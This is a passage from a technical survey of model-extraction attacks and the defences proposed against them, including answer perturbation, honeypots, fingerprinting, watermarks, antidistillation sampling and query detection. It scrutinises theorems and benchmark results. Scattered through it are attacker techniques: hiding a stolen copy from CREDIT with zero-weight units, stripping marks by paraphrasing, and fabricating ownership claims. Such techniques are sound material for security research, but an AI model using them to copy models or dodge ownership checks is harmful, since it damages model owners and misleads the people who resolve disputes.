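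The last column also applies to ModelGuard-S. Because the defence never changes the top label, an attacker can ignore the scores and run the best labels-only attack. For three of the four targets, this gives a better copy than any attack Tang and colleagues list against ModelGuard-S. The defence makes full scores roughly as useful to an attacker as bare labels, which helps customers who need the scores, for example to spot unfamiliar inputs, but it doesn't stop the leak through the labels. For CIFAR-10, ModelGuard-S reduced the highest fidelity only from 89.72% to 87.14%, and Tang and colleagues acknowledge that no defence that preserves the top label can do much for a target with so few classes.

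### QUEEN and the number of honest answers

QUEEN (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) is designed to sabotage the training of an attacker's copy. It maps each query to a point in two dimensions, where inputs of the same class form a cluster, and tracks how much of each cluster's central region the queries have covered. Once coverage of a region passes a threshold, QUEEN starts to falsify answers there. Even before then, it distorts the scores for queries outside the region in a way meant to preserve their top labels.

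QUEEN's false answers are meant to reverse the effect of training. With the usual loss function, each training step changes the copy's raw score for a class in proportion to the difference between the answer it receives and its current probability. Suppose the target gives "dog" a probability of 0.9 and the copy gives it 0.6. The true answer is 0.3 above the copy's probability, so it would raise the copy's score for "dog". QUEEN instead returns 2 × 0.6 − 0.9 = 0.3, which is 0.3 below the copy's probability and so lowers the score by the same amount.

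Chen and colleagues prove that this formula reverses the training step, but to use it the owner must know the copy's current probability. QUEEN estimates that probability by averaging the predictions of the owner's stand-in models. If the real copy gave "dog" a probability of 0.2, the false answer of 0.3 would push that probability in the right direction. The theorem also assumes that the attacker trains on the false answers without trying to correct them.

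A theorem labelled "Certifiability" is meant to help the owner decide how many honest answers to allow. It sets the limit at

η ≤ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²),

where η is the number of honest answers, ε is an error rate for the copy and δ is a probability. For ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the limit is 184. An owner might conclude that an attacker with 184 honest answers has at most a 5% chance of making a copy with less than 10% error.

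The proof does not establish this. It applies Hoeffding's inequality to the gap between a copy's error on the queried inputs and its error on new ones. With 185 random inputs, this gap is at most 0.1 with at least 95% probability, so 185 answers are enough for an attacker to measure a copy's error reliably. With fewer answers the measurement is less reliable, but the copy may still be very accurate. For the one-feature threshold, three well-chosen queries are enough to build a copy with at most 6.25% error. The inequality also requires the copy to be fixed before the inputs are drawn, which is not true of a copy trained on them.

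A model's owner needs the opposite kind of result, a lower bound on the number of answers any attacker must obtain to succeed. The counting bounds described earlier provide this, but they are weak for large models.

Chen and colleagues also restate ModelGuard's theorem, which applies to any defence that changes the scores. They do not calculate how much uncertainty QUEEN's answers leave, so the theorem gives no figure for QUEEN. The theorem also has the same gap between scores and labels.

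QUEEN sometimes changes the top label, as in the example with the dog. This makes the labels less useful to an attacker, but it lowered the service's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 92.74% to 90.01%. A copy trained directly on the answers was 10% accurate, no better than guessing. Using only the top labels raised the copy's accuracy to 81.17%, and the Partial Bayes attack raised it to 84.24%, compared with 87.42% with no defence. Chen and colleagues concede that QUEEN has limited effect if the attacker can recover the correct top label.

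### MISLEADER's bounds on gaps

Some defences look for unusual queries, which fails if the attacker's queries resemble everyone else's. *MISLEADER* (Cheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) treats all queries alike. It replaces the target model with three stand-ins of different designs and averages their predictions. Each stand-in is trained to match the target on the original training images. At the same time, a simulated attacker keeps training a copy on the stand-in's answers to cropped, flipped and recoloured images, and the stand-in is trained to make that copy's predictions wrong.

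Cheng and colleagues prove one theorem about how well the results of this training carry over to new inputs. The training objective combines how closely the stand-in agrees with the target and how poorly the simulated copy matches the stand-in. The theorem bounds the difference between the objective's value on n training examples and its value over all inputs. The bound shrinks as n grows and is looser for more flexible classes of model. It assumes that the attacker's queries follow the same distribution as the training data.

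The theorem allows the owner to trust a measurement, but it does not guarantee a favourable one. If the simulated copy matched the stand-in perfectly in training, the theorem would only help to show that it also matched on new inputs.

The other theorem covers attackers who have no data and generate synthetic queries. It compares the copy's loss (a measure of its disagreement with the target) on synthetic and real inputs:

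|loss on real inputs − loss on synthetic inputs| ≤ 2ρLW.

Here W is the Wasserstein distance, the average distance the synthetic inputs would have to move to become the real ones. The constants ρ and L limit how abruptly the loss and the models can change.

Cheng and colleagues suggest that MISLEADER makes copying harder by increasing W. This may be true, but the theorem does not show it, because it gives only an upper bound on the gap. If the copy's loss is 0.05 on synthetic inputs and the right-hand side is 0.1, its loss on real inputs is between 0 and 0.15. Doubling W widens the range to between 0 and 0.25, so a perfect copy is still possible.

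In tests on CIFAR-10, MISLEADER reduced the copy's accuracy from 87.36% to 40.70% against an attacker without data who used 20 million queries and trained on the scores. The service's own accuracy rose slightly, from 94.91% to 95.46%. Against a different attack that used only the labels and 8 million queries, the copy's accuracy fell from 84.67% to 71.04%. An attacker who receives scores can choose to ignore them, so 71% is the better guide to how much protection MISLEADER gives. Cheng and colleagues leave attackers who adapt to the defence for future work.

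### Removing information from a language model's logits

A language model computes a score, called a logit, for every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. These logits can help an attacker much more than the chosen token alone. For example, a model might choose "dog" after two different prompts but rank "wolf" second in one case and "puppy" second in the other. A copy trained on the logits can learn from that difference.

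*Towards Distillation-Resistant Large Language Models* (2026) proposes transforming the logits to minimise the conditional mutual information I(X; Z | Y). This measures how much the logits Z reveal about the input X to someone who already has the label Y, which here is the token itself.

The total information in an answer is the sum of two parts:

I(X; Y, Z) = I(X; Y) + I(X; Z | Y).

The defence reduces only the second part. Even if it reduced that part to zero, the attacker would still have everything the labels reveal, which is up to 15.6 bits per label for a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens. An attacker who trains on the text alone never uses the logits, so transforming them makes no difference if the service still produces the same text, whereas antidistillation sampling changes the text.

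As with ModelGuard, deriving a cap on fidelity from this quantity would require a theorem about how good a copy an attacker can make from labels alone. The theorem would have to cover every training method, because a small amount of information per answer can add up over millions of answers.

### A honeypot for language-model attackers

Attackers with a small query budget may choose their next question from topics mentioned in earlier answers. In *Let Them Steal*, Dai and Dong (2026) use this habit to lead attackers towards facts that are true but of little use. For a medical service, they built a "honeypot" of 1,500 topics such as humoral pathology, an obsolete theory of disease. The answer on each topic mentions three others.

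The service gives each session a suspicion score based on the number of queries so far, their length, and their use of words such as "define" and "explain". Once the score passes a threshold, the service adds a sentence mentioning a honeypot topic to its ordinary answers. None of the 8,242 benign test queries triggered the defence.

Dai and Dong define the attacker's advantage as the copy's performance after B queries minus its performance before any. This allows for what the attacker could do without queries, so a proved limit on it would be close to a certificate. Their theorem, however, bounds the share of queries that the attacker spends on the honeypot. After detection at query t₀, the expected share is at least

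1 − (1 − k/(m + k))^(B − t₀),

where m is the number of topics on the attacker's list at that point and k is the number of honeypot topics that each hint adds. The theorem assumes that the copy is at least as uncertain about honeypot topics as about real ones. It also relies on the attacker choosing the topics about which the copy is most uncertain.

The formula looks too optimistic. It has the same form as the chance of picking at least one honeypot topic in B − t₀ random draws, so it approaches 100% in any long session. With m = 100, k = 3, 500 queries and detection at the fifth query, it gives more than 99.99%, whereas the share Dai and Dong measured with 500 queries was 75.5%. With k = 3, the formula would match that result only if the attacker had more than a thousand topics on the list after five queries.

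Even a correct bound on wasted queries would not limit the copy's quality. If three quarters of the queries are wasted, the attacker can send four times as many, until the honeypot runs out of topics. In the main experiment, 500 queries produced a copy that agreed with the target on 62.3% of medical exam questions without the defence and 54.1% with it. Doubling the number of queries raised agreement to 57.2% for the defended service.

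The defence's effect also depends on how the attacker chooses and sends questions. The defence reduced agreement by only 0.94 percentage points when attackers sent questions similar to those in the exam, and by 1.1 points when they followed topics as before but split the questions over 20 sessions. Both reductions are within the variation between repeated runs.

### What each formal result covers

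| Defence | Quantity bounded or minimised | Attackers covered | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary differential privacy | Odds that two queries near the boundary have the same true label | Those who use only two noisy answers | Matching and different labels are equally likely beforehand |
| ModelGuard | Error in recovering the true scores (lower bound) | Any recovery method, with unlimited queries | The entropy accounts for everything the attacker knows |
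| QUEEN: reversed training | Direction of a training step | Those who train on the answers unchanged, with a standard loss | The owner's stand-in models predict what the copy would answer |
| QUEEN: "Certifiability" | Gap between the copy's error on queried and new inputs (upper bound) | Those who send random inputs | The copy is fixed before the inputs are drawn |
| MISLEADER: generalisation | Gap between the training objective's value on a sample and over all inputs (upper bound) | Those whose queries follow the training distribution | The loss is bounded |
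| MISLEADER: distribution shift | Gap between the copy's loss on real and synthetic inputs (upper bound) | Those who generate synthetic queries | The loss and the models change gradually |
| Conditional mutual information | Information in the logits beyond the label (minimised) | Those who train on logits | The logits give the attacker something the text does not |
| Knowledge honeypot | Share of queries spent on useless topics (lower bound) | Those who follow up the topics they are least certain about | The copy is at least as uncertain about honeypot topics as about real ones |

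## Proved error rates for identifying a stolen copy

Recent work uses "certified" for a different kind of guarantee. The owner compares the target with a suspect model that someone else is running and decides whether the suspect is a copy. A proof can then put an upper limit on how often the owner accuses someone who built their model independently (a false alarm) and how often the owner mistakes a copy for an independent model (a missed detection).

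Limits on these errors do not limit how closely a stolen copy can match the target. A perfect copy is usually the easiest kind to identify. In the slides for *CREDIT*, a method presented at ICML 2026, Shen calls it a "certified defense" against extraction, but its theorems concern only identification. Identification may deter a thief who plans to sell a rival service, but it does little about an attacker who uses the copy privately to find inputs that fool the target, because the owner never gets to test that copy.

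The false-alarm rate has to be very low if owners test many suspects. Suppose an owner tests 1,005 models, of which five are copies. With a 1% false-alarm rate, the owner would accuse about ten innocent developers, so about two thirds of the accusations would be wrong even if the test caught every copy.

### How CREDIT compares two models

*CREDIT* (Shen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) compares models by their embeddings, the lists of numbers that a network computes in a hidden layer before it produces an answer.

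1. The owner adds independent Gaussian noise, with standard deviation σ, to every number in the target's embeddings. Customers get answers computed from the noisy embeddings.
2. To test a suspect, the owner runs both models on a verification set of inputs that the attacker did not query.
3. The owner estimates the mutual information between the two sets of embeddings, which measures how much one reveals about the other. The unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits.
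4. If the estimate exceeds a threshold τ, the owner declares the suspect a copy.

The noise puts a ceiling on the mutual information:

β = nΔ²/(2σ²).

Here n is the number of independent inputs and Δ is the largest distance between the target's embeddings of two inputs. Each noisy embedding follows a bell curve centred on the true one. Two such curves with centres Δ apart have a divergence (a standard measure of how easy they are to tell apart) of Δ²/(2σ²), and the noisy embedding carries at most this much information about which input produced it. The suspect receives the input but not the fresh noise, so its embedding shares no more information with the noisy embedding than the input does. Over n inputs, these bounds add up to nΔ²/(2σ²).

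This ceiling applies to every model, whether or not it is a copy, so it cannot separate the two groups. The threshold has to do that:

τ = β[1 − ρ·exp(−Qβ/(ηd|V|))].

Q is the attacker's query budget, d is the length of an embedding and |V| is the size of the verification set. The owner chooses the constants ρ and η, both between 0 and 1. Shen and colleagues' intuition for the formula is that more queries should produce a closer copy and so justify a higher threshold, but they don't derive it from how closely copies actually match the original.

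In practice, the choice of ρ matters most. With their settings of Q = 5,000, d = 1,024, |V| = 1,000 and σ = 0.27, and assuming Δ = 1 and η = 0.5, the ceiling for one input is 6.9 nats. The threshold is then 1.1 nats if ρ = 0.9, but 3.7 nats if ρ = 0.5. They measured about 2.3 nats for copies, so the test would miss them all at the higher threshold. The calculation also has to use the ceiling for one input, because the estimator measures information per input and can never return more than 7 nats, whereas the ceiling for all 1,000 inputs together is about 6,900 nats.

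### Perfect separation in the experiments

Shen and colleagues tested CREDIT on two collections of photographs (CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100) and two of protein structures, using four network designs for each kind of data. The attackers trained their copies by distillation, in some cases on answers to randomly chosen queries.

On CIFAR-10, every copy scored higher than every independent model for all four designs, giving an AUC of 100%. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen copy scores higher than a randomly chosen independent model, so 50% is no better than guessing. Four earlier watermarking and fingerprinting methods had AUCs between 41% and 80%. Shen and colleagues wrote their own versions of these methods because no official code was available.

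The noise made the predictions customers received slightly less accurate on photographs. One CIFAR-10 classifier's accuracy fell from 95.70% to 94.67%. The drop was sometimes larger on proteins, where one model's accuracy fell from 50.83% to 46.94%.

A perfect AUC shows that some threshold would have separated these particular models. It does not test whether the formula for τ finds one.

### What the error bounds guarantee

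The theorem limits the two errors as follows:

- Pr[false alarm] ≤ exp(−2|V|τ²/C²)
- Pr[missed detection] ≤ exp(−2|V|(I − τ)²/C²)

I is the copy's mutual information with the target, and C reflects how much a single verification input can affect the estimate. Both bounds come from McDiarmid's inequality, which shows that a quantity is rarely far from its average if no single input has much influence on it. The bounds shrink almost exponentially as the verification set grows. The same argument would work without noise, for any threshold between the average for independent models and the average for copies. In CREDIT, however, the noise helps to set τ, so it affects both bounds. Shen and colleagues find that more noise raises the bound on false alarms and lowers the bound on missed detections.

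The proof sets C = 2(2k + 1)·ln|V|, where k is a setting of the estimator. With k = 3, Shen and colleagues report an estimate of 0.05 nats for an independent model and 2.29 for a copy. If the owner sets the threshold halfway between them, at 1.17, and uses 1,000 verification inputs, C is about 97 and both error bounds are roughly 75%, so the theorem doesn't rule out a test that is wrong most of the time. Lowering both bounds to 1% would take about 40,000 verification inputs, four times the size of the CIFAR-10 test set.

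Even these figures rely on a doubtful step in the proof. For each verification input, the estimator finds the distance to its k-th nearest neighbour, using both models' embeddings together. It then counts how many other inputs lie within that distance in each model's embeddings separately. Two models that arrange the inputs similarly produce low counts and a high estimate. To obtain C, the proof assumes that any one input falls within range of at most k others in each model's embeddings. But with 1,000 inputs and k = 3, an estimate as low as 0.05 requires the average input to fall within range of about 48 others. Each of those counts may change only slightly when one input is replaced, so a similar bound may still hold, but this proof does not establish it.

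### Copies that hide the resemblance

The missed-detection bound covers only copies whose expected estimate is above τ. Shen and colleagues assume, but do not prove, that extraction always produces such a copy. They state this assumption in their proof as "sufficiently close to g", where g is the defended target.

The evidence for this assumption is experimental. In one test, attackers tried to make their copies share less information with the target, giving up as much as 10% of the copy's accuracy. The mutual information fell only from 2.29 to 2.20 nats, and the AUC stayed at 100%. Shen and colleagues call these attacks worst-case, but they are one family of methods, and another method might do better.

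In another test, the attacker repeated queries to average out the noise. The total number of queries was fixed, so each repeat left fewer distinct inputs to learn from. The copy's accuracy fell from 73% without repeats to 51% with two queries per input and 17% with ten. This is good evidence that averaging is a poor strategy when the attacker can make few queries. It does not show whether CREDIT would recognise a copy made by an attacker with enough queries to cover many distinct inputs and repeat each one.

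An attacker may also be able to hide a copy much more easily, by adding units to its hidden layer that have large values varying unpredictably from input to input, and giving those units outgoing weights of zero. The copy's answers would stay the same, but distances between its embeddings would mostly reflect the added units, so the estimate would fall towards zero. Someone who inspected the weights could find and remove these units, though the attacker could make them harder to spot by using tiny weights instead of zeros.

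CREDIT also needs the suspect model's embeddings, which a service that returns only labels or scores does not reveal. To get them, the owner would need its operator's cooperation or a court order. Even then, an independent inspector would have to run the model, because a thief could hand over false embeddings.

### Honest rivals that resemble the target

The false-alarm bound assumes that an independent model shares almost no information with the target. Shen and colleagues define an independent model as one that another developer trained from scratch on unrelated data. But an owner is most likely to accuse competitors, whose models do the same task.

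Two good models for the same task necessarily share information. Suppose the target and an independently trained rival each classify photographs into ten equally common classes with 95% accuracy. They must agree on at least 90% of photographs, so by Fano's inequality (which relates the error in guessing one quantity from another to the information they share) their labels share at least about 1.7 nats. Each model computes its labels from its embeddings, so the embeddings share at least as much. This is above the threshold of 1.17 nats, which is halfway between the 0.05 measured for an independent model and the 2.29 measured for a copy.

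The estimator might return a low value for the rival, since estimates from 1,000 inputs can be far off when each embedding has 1,024 numbers. The theorem does not show whether this happens, because it assumes the low value. A convincing test would need many independently trained models that match the target's accuracy on its own task.

### IPCert and the distance between weights

*IPCert* (Jiang, Fang and Gong, 2023) proves a guarantee against missed detections for watermarks and fingerprints. Both methods use trigger inputs, which the owner's model labels in a way that unrelated models rarely do. The owner either trains the model to give these labels (a watermark) or looks for suitable inputs near the finished model's decision boundary (a fingerprint). A suspect model counts as stolen if it matches enough of the labels.

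A thief who has the target's weights can erase such marks with small, carefully chosen changes. On CIFAR-10, moving the weights by a Euclidean distance of 2 reduced the share of matching labels almost to zero without much loss of accuracy. IPCert counters this by making 10,000 versions of the suspect, each with random Gaussian noise added to its weights, and taking a majority vote on each trigger. Suppose the winning label has a probability of at least p_A among noisy versions, and every other label has at most p_B. The vote then stays the same for any change in the weights smaller than

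r = (σ/2)·(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)),

where σ is the standard deviation of this noise and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. If σ = 1 and the two probabilities are 90% and 10%, then r = 1.28. The vote is stable because the noisy versions of two nearby models largely overlap, so a label that wins clearly for one also wins for the other.

For a watermarked CIFAR-10 classifier, Jiang and colleagues certified that every trigger would match on any copy within a distance of 1.25 from the original. The copies they made by fine-tuning or distilling their target models were between 15 and 18 from the originals. Even if all 10,000 noisy versions had agreed on every trigger, the certified distance would have been only about 3.1 at this noise level.

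Distance between weights is a poor guide to whether one model is a copy of another. Rescaling a ReLU unit leaves the network's outputs unchanged but can move the weights a long way. Changing an incoming and an outgoing weight from 1 and 1 to 10 and 0.1, for example, moves them by about 9. An attacker who extracts a model through its interface never sees the target's weights and usually starts from different ones. The copy may also have a different architecture, in which case the distance is undefined. IPCert's guarantee is therefore best suited to cases where a thief steals the model file and edits it lightly. The owner also needs the suspect model's weights to add noise to them.

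Outside the certified distance, the evidence is again experimental. An ordinary CIFAR-10 watermark, without IPCert's voting, still matched on 80% of triggers after distillation and 61% after fine-tuning. None of 50 independently trained models matched on more than 15%. Jiang and colleagues prove nothing about copies beyond that distance or about false alarms.

### False claims of ownership

A test of ownership also has to withstand a dishonest accuser. *False Claims against Model Ownership Resolution* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) surveys 16 watermarking and fingerprinting schemes and shows how an accuser could use them to claim models that nobody had stolen. It assumes that the accuser must register timestamped evidence before the accused model exists.

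The accuser trains several models, slightly alters ordinary images until all of these models make the same mistakes on them, and registers the altered images as triggers. Other models trained on similar data often make the same mistakes, so a model that someone else builds later tends to appear stolen. Once the accuser's models are trained, generating 100 triggers takes less than 20 minutes.

Liu, Zhang and colleagues tried this against six schemes. With realistic thresholds, the false claims succeeded under every scheme, including claims against Amazon's commercial image-analysis service, Rekognition. Rekognition matched about 68% of the false triggers, although the attackers knew nothing about its architecture or training data. That is above the thresholds for the five schemes that count matches, none of which was higher than 59%.

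IPCert has the same weakness because it strengthens the same kinds of marks and has no bound on false alarms. CREDIT has no triggers, but the accuser supplies the target model and could try to choose favourable verification inputs. For example, easy photographs that any competent model sorts neatly by class would make honest rivals' models look more like the target. A judge would have to draw the inputs at random, as the proof requires, and fix the threshold before seeing the suspect model.

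Liu, Zhang and colleagues suggest that the judge could generate the triggers, or train independent models and reject any claim that also succeeds against them. Developers could protect themselves by training their models to resist altered images. On CIFAR-10, this cut the match with false triggers from 94.3% to 32.5%, but lowered the model's accuracy from 86.3% to 83.1% and made training 3 to 30 times slower.

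Shao, Zhu and colleagues (2025) respond in *FIT-Print* with a fingerprint that is harder to match by accident. The owner registers a 256-bit pattern, such as a small logo, and alters a set of images so that the target's outputs on them encode the pattern. A suspect counts as stolen if it gets fewer than 31.6% of the bits wrong. If an unrelated model's bits were independent coin tosses, the probability of wrongly counting it as stolen would be at most one in a billion. In tests, the method identified all eight extracted copies and raised no false alarms in 144 comparisons with independent models.

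The one-in-a-billion figure applies only to coincidental matches. A dishonest accuser would look for images that make many unrelated models produce the same pattern, and the bits would then no longer be like coin tosses. Shao and colleagues tried such an attack, and it barely changed the independent models' error rates, but they do not prove that a better attack would fail.

For language models, where owners can also look for watermark-like signals in a suspect's text, *iSeal* (2025) proposes a fingerprint that depends on a secret key, with a judge assigning the test questions. This removes the accuser's freedom to choose the evidence, which Liu, Zhang and colleagues exploited. The argument that this prevents false claims is informal and depends on the judge choosing questions that the accuser could not have prepared for.

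## Tests of defences against fixed attacks

When no theorem limits how good a copy can be, the evidence for a defence comes from experiments. In most of them, researchers choose some published attacks and a query budget, train one copy on the target's ordinary answers and another on the defended answers, and compare the two. Everything else stays the same, so any difference beyond chance comes from the defence. This measures how much the defence hinders those attacks, but each copy's fidelity is only a lower bound on F*(q), the highest fidelity any attacker could reach.

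Much of the work before 2025 concerned image classifiers. Oliynyk and colleagues reviewed more than 100 papers on attacks and defences, most published since 2016. The great majority of the attacks trained a copy on the target's answers, and the most common defences perturbed the answers or monitored the queries. Individual papers compared a few defences, as in the ModelGuard tests described earlier, but Oliynyk and colleagues found no comprehensive comparison.

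In *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?*, Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) found that almost every published test of defences that alter a language model's output uses the same simple attacker, who sends each prompt once and trains on all the answers without filtering them. The tests also usually stop straight after distillation. In *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026) show that protection measured at that point may not survive further training.

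### Six attacks under matched conditions

The broadest comparison so far is MEA-Bench, a benchmark from October 2026. Liu, Zhao and colleagues used it in *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?* (2026) to test six attacks and ten defences on language models that return only text. The main tests allow 1,000 queries. Most attacks draw these from a shared pool of 100,000 prompts. Of these prompts, 80% are messages real users sent to chatbots, and the rest are questions from public datasets.

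- SeqKD trains the copy directly on the target's answers.
- Model Leeching puts each query into a template and trains only on the short answer it extracts from the response.
- QEDKS starts from three questions and generates the others from templates and from the target's earlier answers.
- LoRD and SODA also sample answers from the copy itself and compare them with the target's.
- GAD trains a second model to tell the copy's answers from the target's, and uses its verdicts to improve the copy.

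Accuracy is the average score on six public tests of knowledge and reasoning. To measure fidelity, Liu, Zhao and colleagues compared the copy's and the target's answers to 3,000 new prompts using BERTScore, which measures how similar two texts are in meaning and wording, not the percentage of answers that match. They rescaled the scores so that identical texts score 1 and unrelated texts about 0.

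In the tests without defences, the target was Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters, and each copy started from Llama 3.1 with 8 billion. The table gives accuracy, then fidelity.

| Attack | 100 queries | 1,000 queries | 10,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| SeqKD | 60.70%, 0.343 | 61.10%, 0.337 | 60.54%, 0.139 |
| Model Leeching | 61.68%, 0.337 | 61.05%, 0.073 | 56.30%, −0.009 |
| SODA | 60.86%, 0.344 | 61.12%, 0.338 | 61.44%, 0.159 |
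| QEDKS | 59.88%, 0.350 | 59.10%, 0.349 | 57.69%, 0.350 |
| LoRD | not tested | 57.41%, 0.289 | not tested |
| GAD | not tested | 55.80%, 0.148 | not tested |

With 1,000 queries, SeqKD and Model Leeching produced almost equally accurate copies, but the Model Leeching copy had far lower fidelity. It had learned from bare answers, so it could do the tasks without writing like the target. A certificate capping this measure of fidelity at 0.1 would have held for Model Leeching, but it would not have stopped a thief from getting an accurate model.

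More queries did not reliably improve the copy and sometimes made it much worse. F*(q) cannot fall as q rises, because an attacker can ignore the extra answers, so the declines must come from the fixed training methods. After 10,000 queries, for example, 46% of the four-token sequences in the SeqKD copy's answers were repeats. An attacker who noticed this would have stopped earlier or changed the training settings.

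Most of the copies' accuracy probably came from the starting model, which was already a capable assistant. Liu, Zhao and colleagues do not report its scores before training, so there is no estimate of F₀ and no way to tell how much even the first 100 queries added.

### How antidistillation sampling works

Antidistillation alters a language model's answers to make them less useful for training a copy. *Antidistillation Sampling* (Savani, Trockman and colleagues, 2025) does this while the model generates its answer. A language model picks each token at random according to a set of probabilities, and the method shifts those probabilities towards tokens that would make a copy trained on them perform worse. The owner doesn't know which model the attacker will train, so the method uses a small proxy model in its place.

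1. The owner chooses a task to protect, such as mathematics, and a loss ℓ(θ) that measures how badly the proxy, with weights θ, does on it.
2. The owner computes the gradient g of this loss once. It is the direction in which a small change to the weights makes the proxy worse fastest.
3. The owner saves a second, slightly damaged proxy with weights θ + εg, where ε is a small number.
4. Before each new token, both proxies give a probability to every candidate t, and the owner calculates Δ(t) = [log p(t; θ + εg) − log p(t; θ)] / ε.
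5. The target draws its next token with probability proportional to p(t)^(1/τ) · exp(λΔ(t)). Here p(t) is the target's own probability, τ (the temperature) controls how random the draw is, and λ sets the strength of the defence.

Suppose τ = 1 and the target assigns probabilities of 60% and 40% to two candidate tokens. If λΔ is −0.5 for the first and 0.5 for the second, their probabilities become about 36% and 64%.

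The calculation in step 4 relies on a symmetry. Training the proxy on a token moves its weights in the direction that makes the token more likely. For a small step, the loss rises in proportion to the inner product of that direction and g. The same inner product gives the rate at which the token becomes more likely when the weights move along g. Training the original proxy on a token would therefore damage it if the token is more likely under the damaged proxy than under the original. This means the owner does not need to run a separate training step for every token in the vocabulary.

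The derivation covers one small training step by the proxy on one token. It gives no bound for a full training run or for a different model, so experiments are needed to determine whether the defence works.

Savani and colleagues tested antidistillation sampling on mathematics problems, using a target model with 7 billion parameters and a proxy and a copy with 3 billion each. The proxy and the copy came from different model families. When the target still solved 70% of the problems, the copy did worse than it had before distillation. Raising the target's sampling temperature instead did as much harm to the copy only once the target's accuracy had fallen to 20%.

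Even at a score of 70%, some answers have faults that customers would notice. At about that setting, one answer to a question about a painter's sales begins with unrelated words, repeats "fiber" several times and refuses to help before solving the problem correctly. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) shows other answers from this method that contain random tokens or repeat a single character many times. An attacker could also try to filter out such faults, as the next section discusses.

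### Antidistillation in MEA-Bench

To test defences, Liu, Zhao and colleagues used a different pair of models, a Qwen2.5 target with 72 billion parameters and copies that started from the 7-billion-parameter base model. They tested three antidistillation methods against three of the attacks, with 1,000 queries each. The methods were antidistillation sampling; DOGe, which fine-tunes the target to give answers that are harder to learn from; and Trace Rewriting, which rewrites each finished answer. The "No defence" column gives each copy's accuracy and fidelity, and the other columns give the change in each, with changes in accuracy in percentage points.

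| Attack | No defence | Antidistillation sampling | DOGe | Trace Rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SeqKD | 57.62%, −0.019 | −0.8, −0.025 | −1.1, −0.023 | −0.3, −0.005 |
| QEDKS | 63.34%, 0.142 | −3.5, −0.216 | +0.4, +0.038 | −0.8, −0.052 |
| SODA | 57.68%, 0.043 | +0.6, −0.002 | −0.2, no change | −0.6, −0.006 |

The only large effect was on QEDKS, which lost 3.5 percentage points of accuracy and all of its fidelity under antidistillation sampling. DOGe slightly improved the QEDKS copy. Trace Rewriting lowered every score, but accuracy always fell by less than one point. The limited size of the six test sets alone gives each average a sampling error of roughly half a point, so most of the other differences could be due to chance.

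Trace Rewriting had looked much stronger in its inventors' own test. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) reports that the defence reduced a copy's accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice test, to about 10%, close to random guessing.

The defences' weak effects in MEA-Bench are hard to interpret for two reasons. First, the SeqKD and SODA copies had fidelity close to zero even without a defence, so the defences could hardly lower it. These copies had also learned very little from the target's answers, so poisoned answers could not do them much harm. SeqKD's settings allow about 30 updates to the copy's weights from 1,000 answers, while QEDKS makes up to 125 at ten times the learning rate. Second, Liu, Zhao and colleagues do not report how much each defence worsened the target's own answers, so a weak effect could mean that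 the defence was set only mildly.

### Marks that a copy might inherit

Other defences leave the answers useful but embed a statistical mark, in the hope that a copy will pick it up. In a common version, before generating each token, the target uses a secret key and the last few tokens to select part of the vocabulary, say half, as a "green list". It then slightly favours tokens from that list. A copy trained on the text may learn the same preference.

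The owner then measures the share g of green tokens that a suspect model produces after n different openings. A model that has nothing to do with the key should average 50%. Xu, Robey and colleagues (2026), in *Antidistillation Fingerprinting*, prove that such a model reaches a share of g or more with probability at most

exp(−2n(g − 0.5)²).

With 1,000 openings and a green share of 55%, the bound on false alarms is 0.7%. Unlike CREDIT's bound, it holds no matter how closely an honest rival resembles the target, because the rival's developer never trained on anything that depends on the key. There is no bound on missed detections, so the owner has to test whether copies pick up the mark.

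Xu and colleagues use a proxy, as in antidistillation sampling, to make the mark easier to learn. Their method mainly boosts green tokens to which the proxy already assigns high probability. On school mathematics problems, it gave a p-value (the bound above) of 0.01, compared with 0.09 for an ordinary green list that left the target equally accurate. The mark weakened when they mixed unmarked answers into the copy's training data.

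In MEA-Bench, the same method left no usable trace, with p-values of 1 for SeqKD and SODA and 0.88 for QEDKS. The difference may be due to the training data, since the copies in Xu and colleagues' experiment trained on about 7,500 answers to one kind of problem, while those in MEA-Bench trained on 1,000 answers on mixed topics.

The results for two other marks were no better. GINSEW hides a periodic signal in the target's choice of words. Its detector gave unmarked copies scores between 6 × 10⁻²² and 3 × 10⁻²⁰, and the scores for all three marked copies fell within that range. Radioactivity, another green-list method, gave weaker evidence for the marked SODA copy (p = 0.18) than for the unmarked one (p = 0.03). For QEDKS, it gave a p-value of about 3 × 10⁻⁸ whether or not the answers carried a mark, so an owner who trusted it would have wrongly concluded that the unmarked copy was marked.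 The formula for such p-values assumes that the tokens it counts are independent, which can be false for repetitive text.

### What rewriting costs the attacker

An attacker who suspects that a model's answers are marked can rewrite them before training on them. Liu, Zhao and colleagues tried this with SeqKD on the Llama models, rewriting the answers either with the paraphrasing model DIPPER or by translating them into French and back. They call these adaptive attacks, but both methods rewrite every answer the same way regardless of the defence.

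Paraphrasing reduced the copies' fidelity from 0.32–0.38 to 0.14–0.17. It lowered accuracy by at most 3.6 points, and hardly at all for GINSEW. Back-translation reduced fidelity to below 0.09 and lowered accuracy by 5 to 11 points. A thief who only wants an accurate model could therefore accept the loss from paraphrasing, but back-translation would undo much of the benefit of the queries.

The attacker gained little in return, because there was hardly any mark to remove. Radioactivity's p-value was 0.31 for the marked copy, already too high to be convincing evidence of copying, and it rose to 0.53 after paraphrasing and 0.80 after back-translation.

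### Detecting extraction from the queries

Query detectors are meant to identify an attacker before the model has been copied. PRADA tests whether the distances between similar queries follow a bell curve, and SEAT checks for unusual numbers of closely matching pairs. A newer detector uses maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a measure of how different two sets of samples are. It converts each query into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, compares a batch of recent queries with past customer traffic, and raises an alarm if the gap is larger than 95% of the gaps between batches of ordinary traffic.

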